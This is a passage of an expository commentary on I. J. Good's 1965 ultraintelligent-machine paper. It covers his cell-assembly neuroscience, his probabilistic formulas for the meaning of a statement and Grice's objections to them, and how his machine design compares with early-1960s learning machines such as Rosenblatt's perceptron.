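and each unit also receives a constant input of log P(i). These are the terms of Good's equation 5.3. The negative logarithm caused no trouble, because a unit can have a negative input as easily as a positive one. In later versions, Lansner's group interpreted this input as the neuron's own excitability, so no central region has to supply it. They also dealt with overlapping clues by adding units for combinations that often occur together, which is a practical substitute for Good's interactions. Anyone who writes Bayes' theorem as a sum and looks for a network to compute it is likely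 to arrive at these weights, so the resemblance is no sign that they came from Good.

### Recordings of assemblies

Neither Hebb nor Good could record many neurons at once. When Harris, Buzsáki and colleagues (2003) did so in the rat hippocampus, they found groups of neurons that fired together within about 25 milliseconds, a twentieth of the half-second that Good usually assumed an assembly lasted. A thought might still last half a second, but it would then consist of a rapid series of assemblies rather than a single assembly that keeps reverberating.

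In *Imprinting and Recalling Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Yuste and colleagues (2016) created assemblies in the visual cortex of mice by using light to make groups of neurons fire together repeatedly. The neurons later fired together spontaneously, and stimulating a single one could sometimes activate the group. This is good evidence for Hebb's learning rule and for Good's claim that a small part of a well-formed assembly can activate the rest.

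His claim that shared neurons embody associations has also held up fairly well. In recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, related concepts share about 4 per cent of their responsive neurons, compared with less than 1 per cent for unrelated ones. Gastaldi, Gerstner and colleagues (2021) modelled this overlap in *When Shared Concept Cells Support Associations*. They found that two assemblies must share enough neurons for one to reliably activate the other, but not so many that the network can no longer recall them separately. Good's theory has no such upper limit. If each assembly contained a thirtieth of the neurons, as he proposed, even unrelated assemblies would share 3.3 per cent of their neurons by chance, almost as much as related concepts do in the recordings.

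### Replay in sleep

Good suggests in the conclusions that sleep may serve to "replay the assembly sequences that were of greatest interest during the day". On this account, fully active assemblies inhibit the half-formed subassemblies while a person is awake, and the subassemblies have time to organise themselves during sleep.

This is probably his most successful guess about the brain. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded rat hippocampal neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Pairs that fired together while a rat explored were more likely to fire together in the sleep afterwards than in the sleep before. Lee and Wilson (2002) then found whole sequences replayed in the original order during sleep, about twenty times faster. Girardeau, Zugaro and colleagues (2009) showed that this activity matters for memory. They interrupted the short bursts in which replay mostly occurs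 while rats rested after training, and the rats learned a maze more slowly.

Later evidence also gives some support to "greatest interest". Yang, Buzsáki and colleagues (2024) found that sleeping mice mostly replayed experiences they had already replayed during pauses in the task, often while consuming a reward.

Replay while awake is a problem for Good's explanation, since fully active assemblies should have prevented it. Foster and Wilson (2006) found that the sequence often played backwards when rats paused at the end of a run, which is also a problem because Good's subassemblies should favour the forward order.

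Another experiment is relevant to his related idea that sleep sorts experiences into clumps. Ellenbogen and colleagues (2007) taught people to choose between overlapping pairs of patterns, A over B, B over C and so on, and later tested them on pairs they had never seen together. After twelve hours, people who had slept did clearly better than those who had stayed awake on the pairs farthest apart in the sequence. The result fits Good's idea but doesn't show that clumping explains the difference.

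### What became of the central region

Neuroscientists have largely abandoned Penfield's idea that a centrencephalic system brings all the brain's information together. One reason is evidence from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the cortex. Each half could recognise objects that the other couldn't report, although the regions beneath the cortex were intact. A few researchers still defend a version of Penfield's view. Bjorn Merker (2007) argued in *Consciousness Without a Cerebral Cortex* that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness.

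Good gave the region a more modest role, regulating activity, and later evidence supports part of it. Moruzzi and Magoun had shown in 1949 that stimulating the brainstem could switch the cortex of an anaesthetised cat to a waking rhythm, and researchers have since traced several systems in and near the brainstem that control wakefulness. But these systems mostly adjust the general state of the cortex. The fast inhibition that determines which neurons fire comes mainly from inhibitory neurons in the cortex itself, as Milner had proposed before Good assigned that function to the central region.

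### Theories of computation by assemblies

In *Brain Computation by Assemblies of Neurons*, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues (2020) supplied some of the mathematics that Good had found missing. In their model, a brain area consists of n neurons with random connections. At each step, only the k neurons with the strongest input fire. A connection strengthens by a fixed percentage whenever its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron. The researchers typically set k near the square root of n, so an area of ten million neurons would have assemblies of about 3,000 neurons, or 0.03 per cent of the total.

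They showed by proof and simulation that a repeated stimulus produces a stable assembly, and that two assemblies come to overlap more when their stimuli occur together. With some further assumptions, the system can in principle carry out any computation. Their model and Good's both build on Hebb's theory, but theirs doesn't depend on Good's additions to it.

The rule that exactly k neurons fire serves the same function as Good's central control, but the model assumes this rule, whereas Good was trying to explain how a brain could follow one. The rule also applies to each area separately, so several assemblies can be active at once. Because the connections are random, an area has no shape, and the model gives no reason to expect the limit on thickness that Good conjectured. He had suggested that assemblies might be impossible if the cortex were much thicker than its 2 millimetres, and had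 proposed testing this on an artificial network 50 neurons deep and 10,000 by 10,000 across.

Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala (2025) extended the model to sequences. After a series of stimuli has been repeated often enough, the first stimulus activates its assembly and then all the later assemblies in order. Good had relied on dying subassemblies to record the order. The newer model stores it without subassemblies, by strengthening the connections from each assembly to the next.

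## What the meaning of a statement is

Good wanted his network of assemblies to hold meanings as well as words, so he needed some idea of what a meaning is. He thought a translation program could get a long way by looking up words and parsing sentences, without any such idea. But he expected perfect translation to depend on meaning, and thought the design of an ultraintelligent machine very probably would too. He asked what could physically represent meaning in a brain or machine, without trying to define the word, and considered several answers that he didn't adopt.

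### Representations that Good left aside

Good considers representing the meaning of a statement by the class of all statements equivalent to it. He compares this with Frege and Russell's definition of numbers, in which 3 is the class of all classes with three members, such as the class of the words "Newton", "Gauss" and "Bardot". The representation refers only to language, so it might suit a reasoning machine with hardly any senses or limbs. But a chain of paraphrases tends to drift in meaning, as in the earlier example of "cool" and "freezing", so the classes have no clear boundaries. Good adds that the definition of numbers has logical difficulties that would also apply to meanings, and that the classes would be too unwieldy for a machine.

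A single member could represent the whole class. The machine would then need a canonical language, with only one way to express each proposition, and would translate everything it heard into that language. Good considered this an improvement, but inventing the language would be most of the work needed to translate technical literature perfectly. He thought inventing it might be logically impossible, or might "require an ultraintelligent machine to do it!" In the second case, the designers of the first such machine could not use the language.

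Both representations stay within language, whereas human meaning usually concerns the outside world or an imaginary one. Behaviourists avoid this limitation by treating a statement as a stimulus and its meaning as the class of responses it produces in overt behaviour. Good thought this was somewhat realistic, and cited a finding that when people think of a meaning, the muscles that would act it out show electrical activity. He expected the approach to help the machine's teachers, who would see only its behaviour, more than its designers, who had to decide what went on inside. Overt behaviour is also a poor guide to the meaning of many statements. For example, someone who learns in January that a museum shuts on Mondays may not act on it until June.

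### Wisdom's cow

For single words, Good started from a remark by the philosopher John Wisdom. People call something a cow if it has enough of the properties of a cow, and perhaps no single property is essential. In Good's probabilistic version, an object belongs to the class of cows if

f(p₁, p₂, …, pₘ) > 0,

where each p is the probability that the object has a certain quality. Suppose the qualities are horns, an udder, a large body and a moo, and f adds up the four probabilities and subtracts 2.5. A hornless cow scores 0.5, and so does a silent one. A goat, with only the horns and the udder, scores –0.5.

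The probability that an object is a cow depends on its other qualities, and the probabilities of those qualities can depend on whether the object is a cow. In Good's example, a brown patch on the retina is more likely to come from a cow if it has four protuberances that look like legs than if it has six. But a protuberance is more likely to be a leg if it is attached to something that looks like a cow rather than a table. Good accepted this circularity as typical. He inferred that the layers of the cortex can be only a first approximation to how the brain works, since influence must run in both directions.

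A system that reasons in circles can easily count the same evidence twice. If cow and table are equally likely at first, and the protuberances favour a cow by 4 to 1, the probability of a cow is 0.8. The protuberances are then probably legs. If the system treats this conclusion as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 again, the probability rises to 0.94, and after another round to 0.98, although there is no new evidence. Good doesn't explain how a brain would avoid this.

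His definition also mixes up what makes something a cow with how people recognise one. In thick fog an observer might give each quality a probability of 0.3, for a score of –1.3, but the animal would still be a cow. Good admits the confusion but says it was deliberate, and appropriate because the passage first appeared in an anthology of "partly baked ideas". He tries to solve it by distinguishing subjective probabilities, a person's actual degrees of belief, from logical ones, which measure how far the evidence supports a claim. This isn't quite enough, because the evidence in the fog is weak whoever assesses it. The definition needs probabilities based on the full facts about the animal.

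### Meaning as a set of tendencies

Good's own proposal is about subjective meaning, the meaning a statement has for a particular person or machine on a particular occasion. He interprets this meaning as the statement's tendencies to activate each possible sequence of assemblies at each future time. Hearing the statement fires some assemblies, which leave subassemblies active. These subassemblies embody the meaning, and the longest-lasting ones matter most. Two statements are close in meaning if they leave similar subassemblies active, or different ones with similar effects, much as a person can recognise the same cow on different days by different qualities.

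Active subassemblies can hold a statement's meaning only while the statement is in mind, since Good expected most of them to die out within about ten seconds. The tendency to remember in June that the museum shuts on Mondays must depend on changes in synapses. Good's account therefore needs both the subassemblies and the synaptic changes, though in this section he mentions only the subassemblies.

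He also says that people feel they have understood a statement when they recognise that it changed their thoughts or their readiness to act, and that the speaker intended a change of this kind. He then writes that he will ignore the speaker's intentions and take "meaning" as "meaning for us".

### Being told a statement and being told its negation

Let A be the assembly that might fire next, T the train of thought so far, and G the listener's psychological set, or readiness to think in certain ways. Good's first approximation to the meaning of a statement S is the function with the values

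log [P(A | T·G·S) / P(A | T·G·not-S)] (7.1)

for every A, T and G. The upper probability applies when somebody has told the listener S, and the lower one when somebody has said that S is false. In both cases the listener has no reason to doubt the informant. Good also gives a formula for the statement's "effectiveness", in which the lower probability applies when nobody has told the listener anything:

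log [P(A | T·G·S) / P(A | T·G)]. (7.2)

Take the statement "The last ferry has gone", and let A be the thought of a hotel. A stranded traveller thinks of a hotel next with probability 0.3 after hearing the statement, 0.05 after hearing that it is false, and 0.25 after hearing nothing. Formula 7.1 gives log₂(0.3/0.05), or 2.58 bits, while Formula 7.2 gives log₂(0.3/0.25), or 0.26 bits.

The second value is low because this traveller already expected the bad news. If someone who has heard nothing behaves like a mixture of the other two cases, a probability of 0.25 corresponds to an 80 per cent belief that the ferry has gone, since 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. A traveller with only a 10 per cent belief would think of a hotel with probability 0.075, and 7.2 would give 2 bits. Good rejected 7.2 as a representation of meaning because how far someone already believes a statement shouldn't have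 much effect on what it means.

Formula 7.1 avoids the problem only if the listener trusts the informant completely. The last column of the table shows what happens if the listener instead assumes the informant is right 95 per cent of the time and revises the odds using Bayes' theorem.

| Belief beforehand that the ferry has gone | 7.2, full trust | 7.1, full trust | 7.1, informant 95 per cent reliable |
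|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.00 bits | 2.58 bits | 2.09 bits |
| 80 per cent | 0.26 bits | 2.58 bits | 1.67 bits |
| 99 per cent | 0.01 bits | 2.58 bits | 0.21 bits |

If a traveller is 99 per cent sure that the ferry has gone, they will mostly disbelieve a denial, so the denial will have little effect. Good's condition rules this out, but a firm belief is a reason to doubt anyone who contradicts it. For a statement like "two and two make four", it is hard to imagine any listener who could meet the condition. The mixture assumption can also fail, because an undecided traveller may think of checking the timetable, while one who had heard either answer wouldn't bother.

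Good means physical probabilities, which the listener couldn't find by introspection. An observer who saw the hotel assembly firing could use 7.1 as the weight of evidence that the traveller had heard S rather than its negation. In this example, the odds that the traveller had heard S would rise by a factor of 6.

A table of the function would be far more unwieldy than the classes Good rejected. If there were 30,000 assemblies and trains of thought were twenty assemblies long, the meaning of one statement would have about 10⁹⁴ entries for each psychological set. A brain wouldn't need to store these entries, just as a glass doesn't need a list of the blows that would break it, but nobody could measure more than a tiny sample of them.

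### Negation, topics and stray associations

Exchanging S and not-S in 7.1 inverts the fraction, so the meaning of a statement's negation is exactly minus the meaning of the statement. In the example, "The last ferry hasn't gone" gets –2.58 bits for the thought of a hotel. 7.2 lacks this neat property. But 7.1 also cancels anything that a statement and its negation have in common. Both ferry statements make the traveller think of boats, so "boat" may get a value near zero. Similarly, "There is no spider in your shoe" brings a spider to mind almost as reliably as the warning that there is one.

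The formula retains at least some of the topic, because it covers every preceding train of thought. If the traveller later wonders how to reach the island, the thought "not by ferry" is more probable after S than after its negation.

This cancellation also removes some irrelevant personal associations. Suppose the probability that one traveller thinks of a seasick aunt is 0.1 after any mention of the ferry and 0.001 otherwise. Formula 7.2 assigns this association 6.6 bits, but Formula 7.1 assigns it zero because the traveller is equally likely to think of her whether or not the ferry has gone.

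Formula 7.1 still counts other associations that aren't part of a statement's meaning. Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) had already used one against "causal" theories of meaning, particularly C. L. Stevenson's. Stevenson held roughly that a sign has meaning if it tends to produce some attitude in an audience and the same attitude in a speaker tends to produce the sign. Grice objected that telling people that Jones is an athlete tends to make them believe that he is tall, though the statement doesn't mean that. If a listener next thinks "tall" with probability 0.2 after hearing that Jones is an athlete, and 0.05 after hearing that he isn't, the formula gives tallness 2 bits.

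Stevenson appealed to a rule of language that allows athletes not to be tall. Grice replied that the rule presumably exists because "non-tall athlete" makes sense, so the explanation of meaning already relies on meaning. Good would restrict the subjects to "literal-minded" people and robots to exclude a statement's "poetic and irrational influences", which he thought would give its literal meaning. But believing that an athlete is probably tall is neither poetic nor irrational. To select subjects who wouldn't think of it, we would already have to know that tallness isn't part of the meaning, so Good's account is circular in the same way as Stevenson's.

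One test for the difference is whether the speaker could take the suggestion back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker whose choice of words suggests doubt about seeing something red, but who can add that no doubt was intended. Similarly, someone can say "Jones is an athlete, but he isn't tall" without contradiction. The test works well for people who know the language, but they need to understand the statements before they can apply it.

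Good also suggests replacing both formulas with causal versions. The online transcription omits them, but they presumably use the measures of causal tendency that he defines in section 6. The causal version of 7.1 would then be

log [P(not A | T·G·not-S) / P(not A | T·G·S)].

The causal version keeps the rule for negation and gives less weight to far-fetched thoughts. Suppose a statement raises the probability of some odd memory from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Formula 7.1 gives the memory 3.3 bits, more than it gives the hotel. The causal version gives the memory 0.0013 bits and the hotel 0.44. Good's causal measures also take the state of the world just beforehand as given, so thoughts that something else produced at the same time don't count. These measures don't help with the athlete, though, because the statement does cause the thought of tallness.

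Good can accept that result for subjective meaning, since being tall may well be part of what "athlete" means to a particular listener. Grice's objection is stronger against Good's tentative attempts to move from subjective meaning to literal or "true" meaning.

### What the speaker intended

Grice also complained that causal theories leave out what a speaker means on a particular occasion, which he was inclined to think more fundamental than what a sign means in general. He imagined showing Mr X either a photograph or a drawing of Mr X's wife with another man. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he realised that someone was trying to tell him something and not just doodling. On Grice's account, to mean something is roughly to intend to produce an effect in an audience by getting them to recognise that intention.

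The photograph and the drawing could leave Mr X with much the same suspicions and therefore, on Good's theory, many of the same subassemblies. Good can distinguish them only by the thoughts Mr X has about whoever showed him the picture. Grice also counted only the primary intended effect as part of the meaning, so if someone gives a man information to get him to do something, the action isn't included. Good includes tendencies at every future time, so the thoughts that lead to the action would count.

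### Same effects, different facts

For a listener who knows argon and krypton only as the names of gases, "This lamp contains argon" and "This lamp contains krypton" have practically the same effects on later thoughts, apart from the name itself. Good's function for this listener therefore hardly distinguishes the two statements, even though one can be true while the other is false.

Good's partial answer is to extend the function over several subjects. A chemist would draw different conclusions from the two statements, so the statements would differ in what Good calls "multisubjective" meaning. He adds that this might approximate to true meaning, "if there is such a thing". But he doesn't explain how to choose the subjects, and if they all share a mistake about krypton, that mistake becomes part of the word's meaning.

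On Good's account, a statement S can have a meaning even if nobody has ever made it, because his probabilities describe what would happen if somebody told the listener S. But a statement nobody has made has left no subassemblies, so the tendency exists before the subassemblies that supposedly embody it. A grammatical sentence of a million words is harder to accommodate, because no listener could follow it and its main effect would be boredom.

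The largest gap in the account is that Good doesn't explain how the tendencies of a new statement, such as "The ferry has gone but the bus hasn't", follow from those of its parts. People understand most sentences the first time they hear them, because they know the words and how the words combine.

### Truth, use and distribution

Truth-conditional theories work much better here. They identify the meaning of a statement with the conditions under which it is true, and these depend in a regular way on the statement's parts. If the ferry and the bus are each as likely to have gone as not, independently of each other, the statement that both have gone has a probability of 1/4. It therefore carries –log₂(1/4), or 2 bits, of information, whatever it makes anyone think of. Good cites the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel on measures of this kind, which use logical probabilities. He considered this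 "objective" information slightly more controversial than the version based on a person's own probabilities.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel point out that communication theory isn't concerned with meaning, and quote Shannon's remark that semantic aspects are "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Good applied the theory's logarithms to meaning anyway. He had some encouragement from Warren Weaver, who wrote in *The Mathematics of Communication* (1949) that the technical problem overlapped with the problems of meaning and effectiveness more than one might suspect. Good also calls 7.2 "effectiveness", and may have taken the word from Weaver, whom he cites.

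A theory of truth conditions easily distinguishes statements about argon from statements about krypton. But in its simple form it gives every logical truth the same meaning, as Good's own definition of a proposition does. A designer also can't use it to work out what should happen inside a machine when someone makes a statement.

Good's account is closer to Ludwig Wittgenstein's view, often shortened to "meaning is use", because both concern what people do with language. But use has standards of correctness, which tendencies lack. Someone who thinks "noisome" means "noisy" will think of traffic on hearing that a street is noisome. On a use theory, this person has misunderstood the word, which English speakers use for bad smells, but on Good's theory noise is simply part of the statement's subjective meaning.

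The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that the meaning of an expression is closely related to its distribution, the contexts in which it occurs. Word vectors depend on this idea. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, applied it to whole sentences in a way that closely resembles Good's formulas. They represented a text's meaning, for a given language model, by the probability the model assigns to every possible continuation. To compare two texts, they sampled twenty continuations of each, up to twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They then computed the log-probability of each continuation after each text, adjusted for length, and averaged the differences between the two texts.

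In Good's notation, with T and G left out, this amounts to comparing two statements by their values of 7.2:

log [P(A | S₁)/P(A)] − log [P(A | S₂)/P(A)] = log [P(A | S₁)/P(A | S₂)].

The prior probability of A cancels out, which removes the dependence on prior belief that made Good reject 7.2. Formula 7.1 is the special case in which the second statement is the negation of the first, so Good didn't need negation to judge whether two statements are close in meaning.

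Liu and colleagues compared their distances with people's ratings of how similar pairs of texts were. With Falcon-7B, an open language model, the average correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.76 for a model trained specifically to judge similarity. When they used only Falcon-7B's predictions for the next token, the correlation was 0.22, partly because common words such as "The" are likely to come next whatever the text means. This suggests that Good was right to include whole sequences of later thoughts in his verbal account, and that the next assembly alone, after a single train of thought, would be a poor guide to meaning.

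The method was less successful with logical relations. Liu and colleagues also tried to determine which of two words was more general, such as "animal" rather than "dog". They took passages containing the words from Wikipedia and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each passage with one word or the other in place. The models did 13 to 18 percentage points better than guessing. A truth-conditional theory would give the right answer by definition, if someone had supplied the truth conditions.

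A continuation is also only more text. Liu and colleagues report an objection by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Since these intentions lie outside language, Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained on text alone can't learn meanings, even in principle. Good also left out speakers' intentions, but he wanted his machine to have sight, touch and perhaps artificial limbs, so that "cow" could lead to thoughts about an animal in front of it.

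## The proposed machine beside other research of the early 1960s

Good does not expect anyone to draw up plans for the ultraintelligent machine until many people have "talked big" and others have "built small". But he describes parts of it throughout the paper, and together they make a rough design. Most of them resemble something another researcher had already proposed or built.

### The network and its radio links

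The largest part of the machine is an artificial neural network on the scale of a brain. Good thinks it will probably have to be ultraparallel, because he doubts that a computer's speed can make up for having fewer working parts. He expects computers to run about a million times as fast as neurons, but the cortex has about five billion neurons. If each neuron counts as one working part, the cortex still has a 5,000-fold advantage over a computer that does one thing at a time. Good admits that this isn't conclusive, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may use many of its operations to guard against failures. A machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

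Wiring such a network would take five trillion connections, since each of its five billion neurons has 1,000 synapses. Good proposes giving many of the elements a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, with a range much shorter than the machine. Each receiver has filters for many frequencies. If neuron A transmits on a frequency close to one of neuron B's filters, A is connected to B. More accurate tuning makes the connection stronger, and reward improves the tuning. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good still recommended radio thirty years after the first draft, because it would save "an enormous amount of wiring" if it were possible.

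Good's radio-linked network would have been difficult to build. A neuron with 1,000 adjustable connections needs about 1,000 filters, and at Good's price of ten dollars per neuron, each filter could cost at most one cent. Bandwidth would also have limited the network's speed. A channel carrying a billion pulses a second, the rate Good expected large computers to reach by 1980, takes up roughly a gigahertz of the radio spectrum. A thousand such channels would need a terahertz, far more than any radio equipment of the time could handle. At 1,000 pulses a second, which is closer to a neuron's rate, they would need only about a megahertz. Radio might therefore have given the network as many connections as a brain or the speed of a computer, but probably not both. Good also describes links only between neighbouring neurons, although Milner's theory, which he was revising, relies on long fibres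 as well.

### The rest of the machine and its education

The network would use an ordinary electronic computer for the kinds of reasoning that people can reduce to rules. In the 1959 IBM lecture, Good compared this division of labour to the one between the conscious and unconscious minds. The machine would also have a large but fairly slow information-retrieval system. This would cost several million dollars, which he thought would add little to the total cost. The machine could also film all its experiences and accurately record when they happened, giving it perfect recall "without hypnotism".

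Good proposed giving the machine senses and limbs, making it "something of a robot", because a person would do much of the teaching and it is easier to teach a pupil whose activity one can see. In the 1962 essay, Good expected training to start with demonstrations, rewards and punishments, as it does with a baby, and then move on to conversation. Ordinary language would make the teaching quick and later let the machine teach its instructor.

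Good is much less clear about how a reward would reach the right synapses. Under his learning rule, a synapse has a small chance of growing stronger whenever it helps to make a neuron fire. Suppose the machine sees a cow and says "table". The synapses that produced "table" helped neurons to fire, so the rule would tend to strengthen them. Punishment has to reverse this, but Good gives no formula for it. He assumes that babies have "pleasure centers" that provide reinforcement when a sound they make matches one they have heard, but he doesn't explain how these centres would change each synapse's chance of growing stronger.

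He had a more developed idea of how a machine could reward itself. In the lecture he suggested that it could reinforce its own procedures whenever it found a better way of classifying its experiences. To test whether a classification was better, he proposed in a note to the 1962 essay, the machine could check whether the members of each class resembled one another in properties it hadn't used to sort them. If it sorts animals by shape and then finds that those in each group also make similar sounds, it has probably sorted them well. It should then reinforce the procedure and start using sound too, at first with a small weight.

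### Price and date

The paper's estimate of a hundred billion dollars is for ten billion artificial neurons at ten dollars each. In the lecture, Good gave ten billion as the number of neurons in the whole brain and about a hundred billion as the number in the entire nervous system. He meant the estimate to cover "a whole man" too, but a hundred billion artificial neurons would cost a trillion dollars. The estimate also leaves out running costs. At one watt per neuron, ten billion neurons would use ten gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large power stations. Good does mention that cryogenic (very cold) components would use little power.

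The network Good suggested for testing whether the thickness of the cortex matters would contain five billion neurons and cost $50 billion. He wanted to try smaller networks first, but he reports in the 1962 essay that R. A. Fairthorne had warned him that experiments with too few components could be very misleading.

Good thought money could partly replace ingenuity. He guessed that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be no better than a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion. If a component cost as much as a neuron, the well-designed machine would cost $10 billion and the other $100 trillion, far more than the whole world produced in a year. Theory was therefore far cheaper, which is a fair defence of a paper that is mostly theory.

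Good's dates became more cautious over a few years. In the lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1988. This assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought "odds on". In the 1962 essay he guessed 1978. In the 1965 paper he claimed only that the machine would probably arrive before 2000, and by 1980 he expected no more than impressive work by people and computers in partnership.

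### Partnership and randomized chess

The mathematician Max Newman told Good in 1946 that a computer could serve a mathematician as "rough paper". Good thought a chess player could already use one this way quite effectively. The player would supply the imagination, but Good pointed out that much of a master's imagination is routine, so a program might look imaginative to an amateur.

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had made the best-known case for such partnerships in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He also treated them as a stage on the way to machines that would outdo the human brain, and mentioned an estimate that machines might begin to do much serious thinking on their own by 1980. Good doesn't name Licklider, but writes that people sometimes call the relationship "symbiotic" and that "biomechanical" would be a better word. Good had used "symbiosis" himself in the lecture, before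 Licklider's article appeared, but for a computer joined to a partly random network rather than to a person.

Chess appealed to Good because it raises the problems of artificial intelligence in a form that is fairly easy to program. His worry was that a program could beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". In "randomized chess", White's back-rank pieces start in random order, with the bishops on opposite colours, and Black's mirror them. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen, 5 for the king and 6 ways to arrange the rooks and knights. Dividing by 2, because every position has an equivalent with left and right reversed, gives

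4 × 4 × 6 × 5 × 6 ÷ 2 = 1,440.

Halving the total is correct only if castling works the same way on the left and right, and Good doesn't mention castling. Bobby Fischer's later version, Chess960, keeps castling by requiring the king to start between the rooks. This leaves 960 of the 2,880 arrangements, with mirror images counted separately.

### IBM's request to assess the perceptron

Good told Banks that he had made the first evaluation of Rosenblatt's perceptron, at IBM's request. IBM must have asked him by December 1958, because he assessed the perceptron in detail in a lecture at its Yorktown Heights laboratory on 17 December 1958, which IBM issued in print on 2 June 1959. Barrat dates the request to 1960, and in the interview Good recalled that his weeks at IBM came after he resigned from GCHQ, which he left in 1959. He may have resigned some time before he left, or confused the order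 of events 35 years later.

The perceptron he examined had a mosaic of sensory points, connected at random to a layer of "association units". Each unit added up the active points that excited it, x, subtracted those that inhibited it, y, and multiplied the result by its current "value" v:

output = (x − y) × v.

If five active points excite a unit, two inhibit it and its value is 2, the output is 6. The units fed two possible responses, and the experimenter chose which one should send back reinforcement. The reinforcement raised the value of the units connected to that response. If the value of the unit in this example rose from 2 to 3, its output would rise to 9.

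Good was lukewarm about Rosenblatt's work. He credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name and getting a lot of publicity, which had helped to bring in a grant of $100,000. He also credited him with thinking hard about inhibition and attempting theorems that showed why mathematicians should work on the subject. But two people had told Good that, at a symposium three weeks earlier, Rosenblatt had withdrawn his old mathematical results in favour of new ones and then said that the new ones were wrong too. As far as Good knew, the experiments had not yet been properly reported.

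The perceptron was rumoured to be able to tell squares from circles. Good thought this was possible because, after enough examples, any new square would cover much the same area as one the machine had already been shown. He compared this to superimposed coding on punched cards. His explanation implies a serious weakness, though he doesn't spell it out. A square five points wide still covers 80 per cent of the same points after moving one point sideways, but none of them after moving five. A perceptron that depended on overlap would therefore need examples of squares all over its field to recognise them everywhere.

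Good still supported the work, along with efforts to program logic, geometry and chess. He also mentioned a proposal to simulate animals with very few neurons, and said he was "rather shaken by the idea of a large steel lobster" wandering about the county. By the time he drafted the 1965 paper, Rosenblatt had proved an important theorem about simple perceptrons. If some setting of a perceptron's adjustable connections classifies all the training examples correctly, correcting its errors one by one will eventually find such a setting. Good cites the 1962 book with the proof, but mainly for its survey of neurophysiology, and he doesn't discuss the theorem. This was a missed opportunity, because his own account of teaching lacks a rule that responds to errors.

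### Other learning machines

Several of the ideas Good used had appeared at a single symposium on the mechanisation of thought processes, held by Britain's National Physical Laboratory in November 1958. Rosenblatt, Uttley, McCulloch and Oliver Selfridge gave papers there. These researchers belonged to a small circle. In *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, Selfridge recalls working at MIT with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, alongside McCulloch and Pitts. Good reports that Wiener told him the McCulloch–Pitts model of the neuron was based on Wiener's own unpublished work.

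Selfridge's paper described Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition scheme in which many simple "demons" examine an input at once. Each demon shouts louder the more evidence it finds for its own pattern, and a final demon picks the loudest. Good cites the paper as the source of the principle behind his resonating library circuits, which also respond all at once and compete on the strength of their responses. He credits Marvin Minsky and Selfridge, who had studied learning in random networks, with an earlier use of the "crude" form of Bayes' theorem.

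Uttley came closest to Good's idea that physical connections could represent probabilities. He and a colleague, G. Russell, had suggested that a nerve might use a time delay to represent the information in an event of probability P, which is –log P. If an event with probability 1/8 has a delay of 3 units, and the same event together with a second one has probability 1/32 and a delay of 5, the difference of 2 units represents the probability of the second event given the first, 1/4. Good pointed out that delays could represent mutual information and weight of evidence in the same way, but he expected the brain to use several methods.

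Uttley had also built a small machine with nine photocells connected through leaky condensers, which gradually lose their charge, and trained it to recognise T-shaped shadows. The leak acts as forgetting, since connections that aren't reinforced weaken exponentially. Good's synapses weaken exponentially too, on average, if their chance of stepping down is proportional to their strength, so his account of forgetting was less original than the word "mutations" suggests.

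Arthur Samuel's checkers program took the other main approach, programming an ordinary computer without imitating a brain. It scored positions by adding up weighted features, such as an advantage in pieces. It adjusted the weights to bring its immediate score closer to the one it got by looking several moves ahead, which gave it something definite to learn from even without a teacher. Good cites the program as a use of the linear scores that he also recommended for retrieval.

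The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby cared less about design. His homeostat, a machine with four interacting units, changed its own connections at random whenever it became unstable, until it found a stable arrangement. Good found Ashby's view that almost any machine with enough interconnected parts might behave intelligently tempting, but he concluded that some design was necessary because activity would fill the whole cortex without inhibition. The cybernetician Gordon Pask had gone further than Ashby, passing current through a chemical solution to grow metal threads that came to respond to sound. Good listed Pask's 1964 survey of artificial intelligence and self-organisation only because the volume's editor had mentioned it, and he admitted in a footnote that he hadn't seen it.

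| Work | How it learns | Use of probability | Memory | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's machine | Synapses change in rare, random steps | Connections represent information or causal tendency | Overlapping assemblies | Surpass every human intellect |
| Rosenblatt's perceptron | Reinforcement changes the strength of units or connections | Theorems about randomly wired networks | Altered pathways | Show how a network could learn to classify what it sees |
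| Minsky and Selfridge's networks | Estimating the weight of each clue | Bayes' theorem with independent clues | The weights | Find out what random networks can learn |
| Uttley's machines | Recording how often signals occur together | Conditional probabilities from frequencies alone | Stored frequencies | Explain inference in the nervous system |
| Selfridge's Pandemonium | Adjusting demons' weights and replacing poor demons | Little | The demons and their weights | Recognise patterns such as Morse code |
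| Samuel's program | Adjusting the weights of features | Little | Weights and stored positions | Improve at checkers through experience |
| Ashby's homeostat | Random changes until it is stable | Chance supplies the trials | The settings that last | Explain how a brain adapts |
| Pask's threads | Current encourages useful growth | Little | The shape of the threads | Study self-organisation |

By 1963, researchers were already familiar with neural networks, random wiring, learning by reinforcement, the adding of evidence and probabilistic retrieval. Maron and Kuhns had treated probabilistic retrieval more fully than Good, and he took the assemblies from Hebb and Milner. His own contribution was mostly to connect these subjects. He used the overlap between assemblies to explain how a brain could correct for overlapping clues, and he argued that a machine should store meanings because it would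 be cheaper. His proposal was also unusual in scale, as the machine he had in mind would have cost a million times as much as Rosenblatt's grant.

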